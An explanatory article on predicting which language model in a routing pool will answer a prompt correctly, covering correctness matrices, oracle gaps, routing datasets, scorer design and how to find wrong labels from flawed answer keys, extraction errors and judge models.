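# Predicting which language model will fail on a prompt from past evaluation results

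## Routers, correctness labels and the record of past evaluations

A language model router is a program that chooses which language model from a fixed set, called the pool, will answer a prompt. Routing is worthwhile because models differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall ability. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 lightweight models on 15 sets of questions and found that no model was best on every set. Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, while Qwen-Coder and Fin-R1 often led in programming. Some products also use routing, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Hugging Face's HuggingChat-Omni.

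To choose well, a router needs to estimate, before any model answers, how likely each one is to get the prompt right. Much of the evidence for these estimates already exists because developers and researchers constantly test models on shared sets of questions, but most of them publish it in a form that can't be used for this purpose.

### What an average leaves out

A benchmark is a set of prompts with a method for scoring the responses. An evaluator sends each prompt to a model and applies a scorer, which is the rule, test or judge model that turns the response into a correctness label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). The evaluation used in *LLM Router* (2026) compares the final answer with a key for MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), uses GPT-4o to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), and runs the submitted program in a sandbox for LiveCodeBench (coding problems).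 These three scorers all produce a label of 0 or 1, but a scorer that gives partial credit can produce a fraction in between.

The evaluator then usually averages the labels and reports one number per model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) objects to the routine practice of then discarding the individual results. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items, to show that keeping them is practical. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for evaluation results, with an optional companion file that holds the prompt, output and score for each item.

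A correctness matrix collects those single results in a table with one row per prompt and one column per model. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) describes the matrix in EmbedLLM, a public routing dataset, which covers 112 models and 36,054 questions and so holds about four million labels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, calls the table a response matrix and uses rows for models and columns for test items. The chapter also allows for empty cells, where nobody ran that model on that item.

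A benchmark score is the average of one column. Tables with the same column averages can still be very different, and a router could exploit those differences.

### Ten prompts and three models

In this example, three models, A, B and C, answer ten prompts. A is right on prompts 1 to 7, B on prompts 1 to 4, 8 and 9, and C on prompts 1, 2 and 8. A router sends prompts 7, 8 and 9 to B and the rest to A.

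| Prompt | A | B | C | Any model right | Router picks | Router's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
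| Average | 70% | 60% | 30% | 90% | | 80% |

Model A has the highest average, so it is the best single model. Using it for every prompt would score 70%, and a router is only useful if it beats that. The oracle, a hindsight reference that counts a prompt as solved if any model in the pool had a correct recorded response, scores 90%. No model had a correct response to prompt 10, so no router can solve it. The router scores 80% because it gets prompts 8 and 9 right, which A gets wrong, but misses prompt 7, which A gets right.

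An oracle gap is the distance between the oracle and something else, which has to be specified. Here the oracle gap is 20 percentage points for the best single model and 10 for the router.

Suppose we had only the bottom row, which gives the three models' averages as 70%, 60% and 30%. If A was also right on every prompt that B or C got right, the oracle would score 70% and no router could improve on A. If B was right on all three prompts that A missed, the oracle would score 100%. Both cases fit the published averages, so we can't tell from them whether perfect routing would gain nothing or thirty points.

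They are also a poor guide to which models belong in the pool. C adds nothing here because A or B solves every prompt that C solves, not because its score is low. The oracle therefore stays at 90% without C. If B is removed instead, C matters because it is then the only model that solves prompt 8.

The choice of model matters only on prompts where the models disagree, which are prompts 3 to 9 in the table. How often they disagree depends heavily on the pool. In the data behind *LLM Router*, models disagreed on about 62% of prompts in a pool of frontier models and 86% in a pool of small ones, but only 35% in a mixed pool, where more than half of the prompts were ones that every model got right.

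In symbols, write $Y_{i,m}$ for the label of model $m$ on prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts in all. Then

$$\text{best single model} = \max_m \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_{i,m}, \qquad \text{oracle} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m Y_{i,m}.$$

The two formulas differ only in order, since the first averages over prompts before picking a single model and the second picks a model for each prompt before averaging. A router $r$ also picks a model for each prompt, but without seeing the labels, and its accuracy is the average of $Y_{i,r(i)}$. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the oracle as an upper bound rather than a level a deployed system could match. The best routers tested in the paper fell 10 to 30 points short of the oracle.

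Papers use several names for these quantities. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) calls the best single model the "single best solver", the oracle the "virtual best solver", and the gap between them "headroom". The first two terms come from algorithm selection, the study of how to choose between problem-solving algorithms, which goes back to a 1976 formulation by Rice.

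Routers are compared with the best single model, and how that model is chosen matters more than what the baseline is called. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues choose the model with the highest average on the training prompts, then score it on separate test prompts. Li and colleagues choose it in hindsight, from the results. On the same test prompts, the model chosen in hindsight always scores at least as high as the other, so it is the harder baseline for a router to beat.

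### One yes-or-no problem per model

A correctness label records whether one response was scored correct. A router needs the success probability, which is the chance that a new response from a given model to a given prompt would be scored correct under fixed settings. A correctness predictor estimates this probability before the model answers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues point out that most routers consist of such a predictor and a selector, which picks the model with the highest estimate.

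This turns routing among 20 models into 20 separate prediction problems, each about whether one model will answer a given prompt correctly. The predictor for model A can be trained on only the prompts and column A of the correctness matrix. Adding a twenty-first model therefore means collecting one more column and fitting one more predictor, without changing the first 20.

It may seem odd that labels of 0 and 1 can train a function whose output is a probability. The usual method is to penalise the predictor by $-\log p$ when it gave probability $p$ and the model was right, and by $-\log(1-p)$ when the model was wrong. This penalty is called cross-entropy. Consider a group of prompts that the predictor cannot tell apart, on which the model is right 60% of the time. The average penalty is

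$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $0.6/p = 0.4/(1-p)$, so $p = 0.6$. The best the predictor can do is to output the success rate of the group.

Training one classifier to name the winning model for each prompt would be more direct, but it handles ties badly. On prompt 1 in the table, all three models are right, so the "winner" has to be drawn at random, and a router that picks A would be marked wrong two times out of three even though A is right. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues prove that if $t$ models tie for the top score and the winner label is drawn uniformly from them, a router that picks one of the tied models agrees with the label with probability $1/t$. Ties are the normal case in their pool of 66 models. An average of 49 models shared the top score on each prompt of IFEval, a test of following instructions, and an average of 27 did so even on Omni-MATH,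 a set of hard mathematics problems with five score levels instead of two. Treating each model as a separate prediction problem avoids this, because every model that was right gets its own label of 1.

Predicting success case by case is older than routing between language models. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes earlier work on "assessors", models trained on a system's test results to estimate its chance of success on single cases. In one such study, a small assessor could reject almost half of a larger language model's failures before the larger model was run. Shnitzer, Ou and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version for routers in *Large Language Model Routing with Benchmark Datasets*, which reuses the per-prompt results of existing benchmarks as labels and fits one binary classifier per model. They tested it on choosing one model for a whole new task, and later routers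 built on the same framing.

### From a prompt to a choice

A predictor needs the prompt in numerical form, usually as an embedding. This is a list of numbers that a text encoder computes from the prompt so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. The simplest predictor that uses embeddings is k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which finds the $k$ training prompts most similar to the new one and averages each model's labels on them.

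This can explain the router's choices in the ten-prompt example. Suppose prompts 7, 8 and 9 all ask for unit conversions, and their embeddings have the same five nearest neighbours among the training prompts. On those five, A was right twice, B three times and C once, which gives estimates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. The selector therefore takes B, the best choice on this evidence, for all three prompts. Because nothing in the embedding separates prompt 7 from the other two, the router avoids A's failures on prompts 8 and 9 but also misses its correct answer on prompt 7.

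The selector would still have chosen B if the predictor's estimates had been much worse, such as 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Whether the estimates can be trusted as probabilities depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. Across all the prompts where a well-calibrated predictor gives a model 0.6, the model gets about 60% right.

Adding the same amount to every model's estimate doesn't change the ranking, but overestimating one model can. Suppose the estimates on the other seven prompts are 0.8 for A and 0.55 for B. If 0.3 is added to every estimate for B, B ranks first on all ten prompts, so the router sends them all to B and accuracy drops to 60%, below that of the best single model. Calibration also matters when the router accounts for price. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) subtract a multiple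 of each model's expected cost from its expected score before comparing models. A more expensive model must then have a higher expected score by a certain margin, and the router can apply that margin correctly only if the estimates are about the right size.

### Choosing before any model answers

The routers discussed so far decide from the prompt alone, but other systems look at models' answers first. In their survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) reserve "routing" for a single decision that sends the prompt to one model. A cascade starts with a small, fast model, checks the quality of its answer, and moves to a larger model if the answer looks inadequate. In *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish predictive routing, which needs no outputs, from non-predictive routing, which obtains outputs from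 models and then picks one.

Suppose a cascade tries A, then B, then C on the ten prompts, with a checker that never errs. A answers all ten, B receives the three that A failed, and C receives prompt 10, which B also failed. The cascade scores 90%, matching the oracle, but makes 14 model calls where the router made ten. It also depends on a checker that can recognise a wrong answer without the answer key, and real checkers make mistakes. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) observes that a one-step router can choose from the whole pool but cannot revise its choice after seeing the answer, while a conventional cascade can reconsider but cannot freely choose which model comes next.

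A router that works from the prompt alone can still use a language model to read the prompt. Torti and colleagues pass the prompt part of the way through one and stop before it writes anything. In place of an ordinary embedding, they use the hidden state, meaning the internal numbers the model has computed by that point. This still counts as prompt-only routing because no candidate has answered yet. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predictors of this kind, calls them "anticipative".

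Prompt-only routers are easy to test because they output only the name of a model. The tester can look up that model's result on a recorded prompt in the correctness matrix. Replaying a cascade also requires the stored responses, because its checker has to read them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The prompts used for testing must be kept separate from those used for training, and there are two ways to do this. Routing datasets are usually assembled from several benchmarks, and the prompts from each benchmark form a task family. In RouterBench, for example, the school mathematics problems from GSM8K are one family. Torti and colleagues first split every family at random, with 70% of its prompts for training and 30% for testing. The training data therefore includes many GSM8K problems, though not the ones used for testing.

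Their second procedure is a held-out-family test. They train on all the families but one, test on the missing family, and repeat this for each family in turn. A random split estimates how a router will do on more prompts of the kinds its builder has already evaluated. On those prompts, a router can do fairly well with a crude rule of identifying the family and using whichever model did best on it. It can't use that rule on a held-out family, because the training data contain no record of how any model did on that kind of prompt.

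## Collecting correctness labels from many models

Building a correctness matrix takes five steps: choosing the prompts, fixing the template and settings, running every model on every prompt, scoring the responses, and storing the results. Decisions at each step affect what a label of 1 means, so the same model can have different labels for the same question in two matrices even if neither contains a mistake.

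### Choosing prompts and running the models

Lu, Zhang and colleagues describe the whole process for Nine-by-300k, the matrix they built to study how much routers gain from more data. They took 310,371 prompts from 57 datasets covering knowledge, reasoning, code, safety and multilingual questions. All the datasets are public benchmarks except one, an in-house set of questions about patents. They rewrote every prompt in a common format, with an instruction on how to present the final answer so that a program could find it. They sent each prompt once to each of nine models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Every model has a label for every prompt, for a total of 2,793,339 labels.

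Which prompts to use depends on which models are being tested. For their 13 flagship models, Li and colleagues left out datasets that such models had nearly solved. For their 20 small models, they left out datasets so hard that every model did badly. Both choices reduce the number of prompts on which every model would get the same label.

The template matters because it can include worked examples. Hu and colleagues put five before each question in most of RouterBench, but none before its coding problems. In *CARROT*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) used no examples in their SPROUT dataset. They also wrapped each prompt in the model's own chat template, the formatting that model uses for a user's message, to reflect practical use.

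Decoding settings control how a model picks the next piece of text. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to a low 0.2 for every model. Lu, Zhang and colleagues kept each provider's defaults. These are closer to what an ordinary customer gets, but they can differ between models and change later.

Some calls fail because of a network or server error. Li and colleagues retried each failed call up to ten times and, if it still failed, scored it 0, the same label as a wrong answer.

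### Five kinds of scorer

Scoring a multiple-choice question means comparing the model's letter with the answer key, but there is more than one way to get that letter. *EmbedLLM* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes comparing the probabilities that a model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" and taking the most likely. Lu, Zhang and colleagues let the model write a response and look for a letter in a marked box. Suppose the key is C and the model reasons to the right option, but ends with "so the metal is copper" and no box. Box matching gives it 0. Comparing probabilities always yields a letter, but the model can't reason through the question first.

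For mathematics, a scorer checks whether the model's answer has the same value as the key. If the key is 0.5, it should accept 1/2 and .50, and if the key is $x^2+x$, it should accept $x(x+1)$. Plain text matching would reject all three answers.

Unit tests score code by running it. If a prompt asks for a function that finds the nth Lucas number (2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, …, counting from zero), the tests might call the function with 3, 4 and 9 and check that it returns 4, 7 and 76. A program that starts counting in the wrong place fails, even if its code looks sensible. Each problem in MBPP, a set of beginner programming tasks, comes with three such tests. Hu and colleagues nevertheless had GPT-4 evaluate the MBPP answers, so RouterBench's coding labels are GPT-4's judgments of the programs.

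Questions with short free-text answers often use word overlap. A common measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the response} + \text{words in the reference}}.$$

If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the response is "It was Marie Curie in 1903", they share two words, and the score is $4/8 = 0.5$. Lu, Zhang and colleagues use this measure for some reading-comprehension tasks. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, they use METEOR, an overlap measure that can also count synonyms as matches.

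A judge model can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording. Li and colleagues use o3-mini to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers to ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests. Lu, Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini on three open-ended datasets, but only when the rule-based scorer fails. This keeps the cost down, but the judge never reviews answers the scorer accepted, so it can correct only wrong rejections. All five kinds of scorer make mistakes, and the next section covers how to find them.

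### Turning a partial score into 0 or 1

Overlap measures and some judges give scores between 0 and 1. To get a yes-or-no label, a builder picks a threshold and counts every score at or above it as correct. Lu, Zhang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for their yes-or-no analyses.

At that threshold, "It was Marie Curie in 1903" just passes, but "It was Marie Curie in late 1903" fails because the extra word lowers its score to 0.44. The wrong answer "Pierre Curie" passes with a score of 0.5 because it shares one of its two words with the reference. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would reject "Pierre Curie", but it would also reject "It was Marie Curie in 1903".

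A threshold can change which model looks best. Suppose model A scores 0.6 on each of three prompts, while model B scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4. B has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, A counts as correct on all three prompts and B on two, so A becomes the best single model. With a threshold of 0.7, A counts as correct on none and B still on two, so B is the best again.

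One way to avoid this is to keep the fractions, as Lu, Zhang and colleagues do when they compare routers' accuracy. Cross-entropy training still works if the score $s$ takes the place of the label:

$$-s\log p-(1-s)\log(1-p).$$

For a group of prompts that the predictor can't tell apart, the best output is now their average score. This expected score equals a success probability only when every score is 0 or 1.

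*RouterEval* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) uses a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. When a benchmark gives fractional scores, a model gets a 1 if its score is at least 95% of the best score in the pool on that prompt, and a 0 otherwise. If three models score 0.42, 0.40 and 0.10, the cut-off is 0.399 and the labels are 1, 1 and 0, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would give all three a 0. If they score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the cut-off is 0.855 and the labels are 1, 0 and 0, whereas the fixed threshold would give all three a 1.

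The relative rule suits a router that only needs to find the best available response. But its labels mean "close to the best in this pool", so they can't be used to train a predictor of whether a response will be good. Each model's column in the matrix also depends on the other models in the pool, because adding one strong model can turn other models' ones into zeros.

### Human votes instead of correctness labels

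Many requests, such as drafting an apology, have no answer key. A builder can collect preferences for these requests instead. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) defines a vote as one comparison between two models, usually made by a person or a judge who sees both responses to a prompt and picks the better one.

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and choose a winner or declare a tie. They filtered 80,000 votes down to about 65,000, covering 64 models. Those models form 2,016 pairs, so each pair has about 32 votes on average, mostly on different prompts. A correctness matrix is much denser because it has a result for every model on each prompt.

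To cope with this, Ong and colleagues grouped the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score. They treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak", and trained the router to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one. They also collected about 120,000 more comparisons for around $700. An existing dataset contained GPT-4's responses to many prompts, so they generated only the responses of a weaker model, Mixtral-8x7B, and had GPT-4 judge each pair.

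Votes usually feed a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model $i$ a skill number $\theta_i$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Skills of 2 and 1 give the first model a 73% chance of winning, and so do skills of 102 and 101, because only the difference counts. Votes alone therefore can't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and output a skill number for every model in the pool. This gives a separate ranking for each prompt, which a router can use directly, but the ranking still doesn't show whether any of the models will respond well.

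Correctness labels can be converted into preferences between two models. If only one model is right, it wins. If both are right or both are wrong, the result is a tie, which doesn't record which of the two happened. Ong and colleagues used this conversion to add preferences from about 1,500 MMLU questions to their votes.

Votes also take time to gather without a large audience. *RouteJudge* (2026), a platform where users compare the choices of different routers, had collected 109 votes by June 8, 2026. Votes make sense when the quality of a response is a matter of taste. Where an answer key or a test exists, correctness labels are easier to collect and, unlike votes, can train a predictor of success.

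### What to store with each label

A bare table of zeros and ones is enough to train a predictor, but not to check, extend or correct the labels later. A reusable record needs:

- the full prompt, including the template and any worked examples, with an ID and the name of its source benchmark
- the exact model version, the provider and the date
- the decoding settings, written out as numbers
- the raw response, with a flag for failed calls
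- the score before any threshold, with the scorer's version and, for a judge model, the judge's instructions
- the input and output token counts (tokens are the pieces of text that providers charge for) and the prices at the time

Each record in RouterBench's format has an ID, the source benchmark, the prompt, the model's name, its response, the reference answer, the score and the cost. The format has no fields for the provider, the decoding settings or the scorer's version, and its example of a model name is "GPT-4", which OpenAI used for several versions. The records for Nine-by-300k add the provider, the token counts and a success flag.

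The raw response is the most valuable item on the list because a builder can apply a better scorer to it without running the model again. It also shows why a model failed. In RouterBench, Claude 2 scored 42% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to sentences, while the older Claude 1 scored 84%. Hu and colleagues report that Claude 2 declined to answer when uncertain more often than the other models, which may explain part of the drop. A refusal and a wrong choice are both labeled 0, but a different prompt might fix the refusal.

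Token counts are more useful than a dollar figure alone because anyone can use them to recalculate the cost when prices change. At the prices that Li and colleagues list for GPT-5, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a call with 400 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 1.05 cents.

### Reusing old records or paying for new ones

Reusing existing evaluation results makes it affordable to cover many models. Huang and colleagues assembled over 200 million existing results from more than 8,500 models, which no routing project could afford to produce from scratch. Somerstep and colleagues tested their router on existing results from RouterBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, as well as on SPROUT.

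The drawback of reusing evaluations is that someone else chose the models, prompts and settings. If model A's labels come from prompts with five worked examples and model B's from prompts with none, the differences between their labels reflect the prompt format as well as the models. Some evaluations can't be reused at all. Li and colleagues give the example of RouterArena, which compares complete routing systems on 8,400 prompts but releases only their overall performance.

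Running the models anew gives the builder control, but the cost depends mostly on which models are run. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 GPU hours for their 20 small models and spent $2,771.84 on the 13 flagship models, an average of 1.7 cents per flagship label. About $500 of that total went to judge models. Costs varied widely between flagship models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro accounting for about $769 and DeepSeek-V3 for about $16.

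It's often best to combine published results with new evaluations. Someone who wants to add a model to a published matrix can keep the existing columns and evaluate only the new model, provided that the old records contain enough detail to reproduce the template, settings and scorer. Rerunning one of the old models on a few hundred prompts would show whether the reproduction worked.

### The main routing datasets

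The routing studies described here use these matrices most often. LLMRouterBench has two rows because it consists of two separate matrices.

| Dataset | Year | Models | Prompts | Source datasets | Labels | Cost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 2024 | 11 | 36,497 | 8 | about 400,000 | dollars per call |
| EmbedLLM | 2024 | 112 | 36,054 | 10 | about 4 million | none |
| SPROUT | 2025 | 13 | about 45,000 | 6 | about 585,000 | token counts |
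| RouterEval | 2025 | over 8,500 | test items of 12 benchmarks | 12 | over 200 million | none |
| LLMRouterBench, small models | 2026 | 20 | 11,480 | 15 | 229,600 | GPU hours in total |
| LLMRouterBench, flagship models | 2026 | 13 | 12,446 | 10 | 161,520 | API prices |
| Nine-by-300k | 2026 | 9 | 310,371 | 57 | 2,793,339 | dollars per call |

RouterBench grades its multiple-choice and mathematics questions by exact matching and uses GPT-4 to judge code and conversation. Its models, which include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B, date from 2023 and early 2024, so its labels are now more useful for comparing routing methods than for choosing a model. It also includes a separate set of 657 questions about news and Wikipedia articles, for which Hu and colleagues added three systems with web access.

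EmbedLLM contains only open models, both general and specialist. Zhuang and colleagues ran them with lm-evaluation-harness, a standard testing package, and scored every response 0 or 1. This makes EmbedLLM convenient for studying large pools of models, but it can't be used to test cost, so Lu, Zhang and colleagues had to use each model's parameter count as a stand-in for its price.

SPROUT covers science, reasoning, questions about supplied documents, and user requests written by GPT-4. Its 13 models include GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family.

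Most of RouterEval's models are also open. Huang and colleagues divided its table into pools of 3 to 1,000 candidates, picking models that together gave a high oracle score. The models in these pools therefore probably complement each other better than they would if a builder had picked the most popular ones.

LLMRouterBench has the widest range of tasks, including repairs to real software and conversations that require tools. Its flagship matrix would have 161,798 labels if full, but GPT-5-Chat has no labels for the 278 prompts of $\tau^2$-Bench, a test of tool use, because the model doesn't support tools. A builder should leave such cells empty rather than fill them with zeros, unless the router might send that model a request that needs tools.

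Nine-by-300k has by far the most prompts per model among the matrices with no gaps. A smaller version, Nine-by-30k, has 23,027 training prompts instead of 302,371. Both versions use the same 3,000 prompts for tuning and the same 5,000 for testing, so a researcher can measure the effect of more training data without changing the test. The mix of sources is uneven, with over 43,000 prompts from the trivia set SearchQA and only 164 from the coding set HumanEval.

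### Removing duplicates before splitting the data

Benchmarks contain repeated questions, and combining benchmarks adds more. Huot, Kaisers and Lapata found duplicates in EmbedLLM's data while preparing it for *When is Routing Meaningful?*, along with near-duplicates that differed only in the order of the answer options. They removed about 3,000 prompts before dividing the rest into training, validation and test sets.

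If they had left the duplicates in, a random split would have put copies of many test questions in the training set. A kNN predictor would then pick a test question's duplicate as the nearest neighbour and copy its labels, and a trained predictor could memorise those labels. Either would look accurate without having learned anything that helps with new questions.

The effect could be large. If each removed prompt had exactly one duplicate, about 6,000 of EmbedLLM's 36,054 prompts would belong to a pair. Zhuang and colleagues put a random 80% of the questions in the training set, so about 13% of the test prompts would have a duplicate there. Removing duplicates from the training and test sets separately, after the split, wouldn't help, because it would leave the pairs that have one prompt in each set.

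Comparing prompt text finds exact copies, and sorting the answer options first also finds copies with reordered options. Other repeats are harder to catch. Nine-by-300k has 10,532 prompts from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and 14,196 from XQuAD, which consists of SQuAD questions in several languages. A random split can put the Spanish version of a question in the training set and the German version in the test set. The matrix also has 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and another 3,270 from the question-answering part of SuperGLUE, a collection that includes BoolQ, so these may well be the same questions in a different format. The safest approach is to group all versions of a question before splitting and assign each whole group to either training or testing.

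## Finding labels that are wrong

A correctness label is wrong if it is 0 for a correct response (a false negative) or 1 for an incorrect one (a false positive). Some labels also vary by chance, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. But many errors come from problems with the answer key, the question, the scorer or the connection to the model, and collecting more responses doesn't average these out.

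Among a strong model's recorded failures, wrong labels can far outnumber real mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-Sol on 502 questions from four physics benchmarks. The benchmarks' scorers rejected 250 of its answers. Physicists reviewed those rejections and attributed only 12 to mistakes by the model. In 143 cases the question or its answer key was defective, and in the other 95 the scorer had rejected a correct answer. The physicists didn't review the 252 accepted answers, so the audit doesn't show how many of those were wrong.

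### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

People who write hard questions make mistakes in the answers. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the value of $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$, where the angles are between pairs of stars. The answer in the key is $-\sqrt{2}$, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the correct answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, and received a score of 0.

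Other questions have more than one defensible answer. The answer to one problem in CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is the energy of a magnetic system. The problem doesn't specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

To measure how common such flaws are, an audit has to check questions that models got right as well as those they got wrong. Ansari and colleagues did this and found defects in 21 of 56 problems in the CritPt benchmark and 30 of 50 in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. They also cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong. These questions are unusually difficult, and the rates for easier benchmarks are probably much lower.

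Experts can get answer keys wrong even when writing about their own research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. At first, GPT-6 Astra appeared to have failed several problems that it had answered correctly. When the experts rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues also found two prompts that left a convention open, and they changed the key to accept the conventions the models had used.

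A wrong answer key affects a whole row of the correctness matrix. If no model makes the same mistake as the key, the row is all zeros. If a weak model happens to make the same mistake, it gets a 1 while stronger models get zeros. All-zero rows are common. In the data behind *LLM Router*, every model failed on 14% of prompts in the frontier pool, 8% in the small pool and 13% in the mixed pool.

Many of those prompts may simply be hard. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, labelled 51,689 prompts for four of Google's Gemma 4 models. They gave 1,155 of the prompts that all four had failed to DeepSeek-V3, a model from another developer. It solved 47% of those from MMLU and 36% of those from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

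Wrong labels are easier to find from the models' answers than from the labels alone. If ten models give ten different wrong answers, the prompt is probably hard, but if eight of them give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key should be checked. The key may still be right, because the models may have all made the same mistake. The person checking should work on the problem before looking at the key, as the reviewers of CritPt and CMT-Benchmark did.

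### Correct answers that the scorer can't read

An extraction error occurs when a response contains the right answer but the scorer can't find or recognise it. PHYBench, one of the four physics benchmarks, compares the written form of the response's formula with the answer key's. In a problem about the tension in a rope, $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ received no credit although it equals the key, $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Extraction errors accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench rejections that the physicists reviewed.

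These errors also changed the models' ranking. With PHYBench's own scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol 26.5%. Ansari and colleagues then removed 13 flawed questions and used a judge model to compare the answers. All three models scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6-Sol slightly ahead. A router trained on the original labels would have learned to avoid GPT-5.6-Sol, which was at least as good as the other two.

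With multiple-choice questions, the usual problem is that the scorer can't find an answer letter in the response. In Garg and Sagtani's MMLU results, this happened to 12.4% of responses from Gemma 4 E2B, their smallest Gemma model, and 5.4% from Gemma 4 31B, their largest. They excluded those responses and reported accuracies of 53.2% and 82.1%. Counting them as wrong would lower the figures to 46.6% and 77.7%. Excluding them can also bias the results, since models may ramble more on prompts they are more likely to get wrong.

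Extraction errors tend to appear in the matrix as a block of zeros for one model on one task family. A model that does well on most mathematics sets but fails on one may be using a format that the scorer doesn't expect. The builder can check by recording "no answer found" separately from "wrong answer" and counting how often it occurs for each model and family. Rescoring the stored responses then fixes the labels. Builders who write their own prompts can prevent some of these errors. Chandra and colleagues added specific values to questions whose answers would have been formulas, so that a program only had to compare numbers.

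### Truncated responses and failed calls

A token limit can end a response before the model reaches its answer. Garg and Sagtani limited responses to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, which cut off 65% and 57% of them, respectively. For each Gemma model, the scorer failed to find an answer letter in 12.4% of responses or fewer, so most of the truncated MMLU responses must still have contained one. But a letter found in an unfinished response may not be the answer the model would have given if it had finished.

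Truncation hurts wordy models most. On HumanEval's coding problems, for instance, E2B wrote 65% more tokens than 31B. Truncated responses are easy to find if the record includes token counts, since their output token counts equal the limit. Garg and Sagtani recommend a limit that truncates fewer than 5% of responses. However, if the deployed system will have the same limit, a 0 for a truncated response is correct, because success probability is defined under fixed settings.

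Failed calls produce zeros that may be unrelated to the prompt. Failed calls can also affect some models much more than others. In *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional design tasks, Claude timed out eight times and OpenAI's Astra never did. The two systems used different tools, so the timeouts can't be attributed to the models alone.

A label can also be wrong because the scorer failed. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system for generating agent tests, records a 0 when a task times out but a neutral 0.5 when its judge model times out. If a builder counted every judge score of at least 0.5 as correct, each judge timeout would be labeled correct.

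Failed calls usually show up as empty responses, error codes or runs of zeros with similar timestamps in one model's column. Error codes can be ambiguous. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of how online services report failures, describes a provider that used code 400, which normally means an invalid request, for "too many requests". Repeating the call more slowly distinguishes the two cases, because an invalid request fails every time. If repeated calls still fail for reasons unrelated to the prompt, the cell should stay empty.

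### Mistakes by judge models

Judge models avoid many extraction errors but introduce errors of their own. Garg and Sagtani scored the same responses with a letter-matching program and with a judge, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which was also one of the four Gemma models tested. The table gives the percentage of responses that each scorer marked correct.

| Benchmark and scorer | E2B | 31B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
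| MMLU, letter match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MedQA, letter match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |

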